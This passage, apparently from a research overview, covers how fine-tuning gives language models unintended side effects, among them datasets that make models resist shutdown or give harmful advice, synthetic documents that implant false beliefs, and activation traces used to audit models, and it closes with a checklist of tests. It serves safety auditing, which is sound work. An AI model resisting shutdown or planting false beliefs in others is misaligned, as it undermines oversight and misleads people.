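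The researchers searched for datasets with side effects and kept only those, so the size of the collection doesn't show how common such effects are in ordinary data. The standard for inclusion was also fairly low. A dataset had to raise the behaviour above the untrained model's normal range, and at least three of the 75 to 96 test answers had to show some sign of it. Some effects disappeared when the researchers trained on the same dataset again.

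Ye and colleagues tested whether people could predict the effects by showing 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers and asking which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused more than one behaviour, and naming any of them counted as correct, so random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63 percent of trials, and a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86 percent.

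Both scores are less impressive given that always answering "resists shutdown" would have scored about 67 percent, the share of these datasets that made the trained model do so. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave that answer when it missed the behaviour a dataset was designed to cause. When only the designed behaviour counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. This result is stronger evidence than the earlier scores that a frontier model can give useful warnings about a dataset.

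Many of the effects carried over to other models. About 72 percent of the datasets affected all five other Qwen and Llama models tested, and 82 percent affected Qwen3-14B, which is eight times larger than the model used in the search. A trial on a small model may therefore reveal a problem with less compute, but it can't rule one out, because the study didn't search for effects that appear only in larger models. The least predictable effects carried over less often. Only 53 percent of the datasets whose effects all three language models used as auditors failed to predict affected every other model.

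### Raw text and later training

All of these datasets consist of prompts and responses, whereas a raw corpus can affect answers to questions only through spillover. The format of the data seems to matter. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises and insecure code as requests for advice, keeping the content the same, emergent misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. A raw corpus might therefore have weaker side effects on a chatbot's answers than the same material written as conversations, though this experiment didn't include raw text.

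Training on raw text can also have effects that appear only after further fine-tuning. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that ordinary next-token training on documents can link two behaviours associated with the same character. Later fine-tuning on one behaviour then brings out the other, which may be harmful. For example, if a corpus often describes a character who is both blunt and dishonest, later training the model to be blunt could make it more dishonest. A developer who plans to add instruction tuning should repeat the tests after that stage.

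### Facts implanted through documents

Training on documents can also change what a model treats as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 invented or false claims, one at a time. For each one, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents in which the claim was true, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture, using LoRA and the usual next-token loss.

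One false claim was that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. When asked to write smart oven software, the trained model used the wrong temperature. The claims also affected answers only indirectly related to the documents. A model trained on documents about a different law of gravity gave different estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Plausible claims generally persisted in the models' answers, even when the prompt said that training had included something false or when another model generated arguments against the claims for four turns. Generating more reasoning before answering made little difference in a test on Qwen3-32B. Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. The model trained on a false law of gravity applied it to physics problems but could identify it as false when prompted to find errors in a text.

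The researchers also trained a simple classifier to separate true from false statements using the internal activity of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier labeled most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. In those cases, the model represented the false claims much as it represented things it had learned in pretraining.

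Putting a claim in the prompt had a weaker effect. Models that accepted a false claim from a prompt often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports the same difference, even for models trained to accept facts supplied in the prompt. In that comparison, the models trained on documents had seen 10,000 about each fact.

Few real corpora contain thousands of documents supporting one false claim. But a rumour that many news articles or forum threads repeat in different words could have a similar effect, since variety was one of the main reasons the method worked. A developer can list some widely repeated errors in the corpus and test whether the model relies on them in practical tasks as well as when answering direct questions.

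Slocum and colleagues also used the web pages in the mixture to keep the model from mentioning the implanted claim too often in answers to unrelated questions. For the same reason, they started every synthetic document with a fixed marker, which they left out of the loss. The model had this problem when they used neither, but they made both changes together, so it isn't clear how much each one helped.

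### Traces in a model's activations

A developer can also look for side effects without guessing which questions will reveal them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' hidden states before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and recorded the hidden states halfway through the layers. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference:

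$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

If fine-tuning had changed the model's behavior only on text about its subject, this average difference should reveal little about that subject. The researchers used two methods to interpret it. The first converts the difference into a list of related tokens. The second adds a scaled-up version of the difference to the tuned model's hidden states while the model answers an ordinary prompt. When they applied the second method to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

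Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents. They asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained to do. With the traces and five test prompts, the agent identified the broad aim for 91 percent of the models. Without the traces, it did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

The cause seems to be a form of overfitting. When every training document concerns cake baking, the model can lower its loss by shifting its predictions toward baking from the first token, whatever the input. This is similar to the offset that Qiao trained to shift models' predictions toward Wikipedia text. To test the explanation, the researchers removed the part of the change that lay along $\bar{\delta}$. The loss on the training documents rose for all three models they tested, and the loss on general text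 fell for two of them. For the third, Gemma 3 1B, this loss rose slightly, but similar changes in other directions also raised it.

Mixing in general text removed most of the traces. Adding one web page for every ten training documents reduced them considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify the training subject. That is far more than the 1 percent replay that limited forgetting in the Apple experiments. In Qwen3 1.7B, some relevant tokens remained even with two web pages for every training document. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces disappeared at the lowest ratio, but the model also learned the intended facts less well.

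A varied corpus should leave weaker traces than these deliberately narrow ones. Minder and colleagues found almost no traces after broad chat training, and only partly readable traces in models adapted to a wider subject. Clear traces are a good reason to add general text, but their absence doesn't show the model's behaviour has stayed the same.

### Why unrelated answers change

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for these side effects. The explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about where a change will appear and how to remove it.

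According to the first, fine-tuning selects a persona, a kind of writer or character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. The old bird names could come from a modern writer with one unusual habit or from someone living in the nineteenth century. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a Bayesian choice between a narrow and a broad explanation of the training data $D$:

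$$\log\frac{P(\text{broad} \mid D)}{P(\text{narrow} \mid D)} = \log\frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})} + \log\frac{P(D \mid \text{broad})}{P(D \mid \text{narrow})}$$

If both writers are equally likely to produce the old names, the last term is zero, and adding more bird names doesn't change the result. The model then favours whichever kind of writer was more common in its pretraining text, which contains many old books but few modern writers who use obsolete names only for birds. If this account is right, several traits of the persona should appear together, and adding modern answers on other subjects should counteract them, because a nineteenth-century writer would be unlikely to produce those answers.

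Some evidence supports this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies internal features linked to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" feature that researchers could use to increase or reduce misalignment. The LessWrong post also reports that putting enough individually harmless facts about Hitler in a prompt can make a model answer as Hitler, without any training. But it adds that prompting didn't work with the bird names or the German place names. Fine-tuning on those lists must therefore have an effect that putting them in a prompt doesn't, even if a persona is part of the result.

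Li and colleagues argue for the second explanation, that these effects are ordinary learning from data and follow the spillover between similar contexts described earlier. They used the original model's hidden states to measure how close each test prompt was to the training data. Prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers after training. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, while the original models showed almost no relationship.

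They also compared models trained on insecure code with models that had only been told to be evil. If fine-tuning simply selected an evil persona, the two should behave alike. Harm fell with distance in all four fine-tuned models, but the prompted models showed no consistent pattern. This evidence against the persona account isn't conclusive, because the correlation for Olmo was nearly the same with fine-tuning (about −0.65) as with the instruction (−0.66). The researchers also averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model, so distance probably predicts the answer to a single prompt less well.

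The third explanation is that training may move hidden states in a direction that corresponds to a general trait, such as harmfulness, because that is an easy way to fit the training data. If so, different harmful datasets should produce similar directions, and removing the direction found in one model from another model should make the second less harmful.

Li and colleagues found this only for similar datasets. In Olmo, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction learned from insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent. Internal directions can help control a particular model, but no single direction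 seems to fix every model.

These explanations are most useful for choosing tests, since none of them yet lets a developer predict what a new corpus will do. The persona account suggests testing traits that often go together in people, the account based on ordinary learning suggests testing prompts at different distances from the corpus, and the geometric account suggests comparing hidden states.

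### A practical set of checks

Before training, the developer can give a frontier model a sample of the corpus and ask what side effects to expect. The sample should show the formatting as well as the subject matter. In *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), models learned accidental links between format and content, and some rejected true facts because of the way a question was phrased. The developer can use the predictions to choose test questions, but should also draw questions from other sources.

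The main test is a fixed set of questions on subjects outside the corpus. It should cover the date and recent inventions, who or what the model is, practical and medical advice, contested opinions, and replies to a hostile user. The developer should ask both the original and fine-tuned models these questions, using the same sampling settings. A third model, trained on the same amount of general text, shows which changes would have happened with almost any further training.

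Finding a rare behaviour takes many samples. If it occurs in 1 percent of answers, the chance of missing it in 300 independent answers is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent. With 50 answers, the chance is about 60 percent. The wording of a question also affects the answers. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions, the average harm score for a question could vary by more than 50 points out of 100. Testing several versions of each question is therefore better than collecting many answers to one version.

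Some questions should also resemble the corpus. In another experiment reproduced in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, a model trained on fish recipes, some with a poisonous ingredient, gave dangerous advice when a prompt mentioned the sea. A developer who asked only neutral questions would have missed this. As in the test for partisan opinions, the developer can ask the same question in a prompt that resembles the corpus and in an ordinary chat.

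A base model may not answer questions, but its next-token probabilities can reveal a change more directly. The developer can write the start of a sentence, such as "The most important recent invention is the", and compare the probabilities of "telegraph" and "smartphone" before and after training. If the probability of "telegraph" rises twentyfold, from 0.0001 to 0.002, 300 sampled continuations would still probably contain no example of it.

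These tests are worth running on several saved versions of the model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually increases as the loss on the training data falls, so an earlier version may fit the corpus almost as well with fewer side effects. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that neither LoRA nor weight decay, which keeps weights small, did much to stop unsafe behaviour from spreading beyond the training subject. The rate of unsafe behaviour within that subject predicted the rate outside it, so an unwanted trait in answers about the corpus's subject is a reason to test more widely.

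If a side effect appears, the developer can look for its source by training short runs with different parts of the corpus removed, then drop the part responsible or add more general text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reverse emergent misalignment. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that much of an apparently rapid recovery came from differences in response length between the harmful and harmless data. After correcting for length, the researchers could make models misaligned again with more harmful data. Anyone who uses this remedy should match the new data's length and format to those of the original data, and repeat the full set of tests after any further training.
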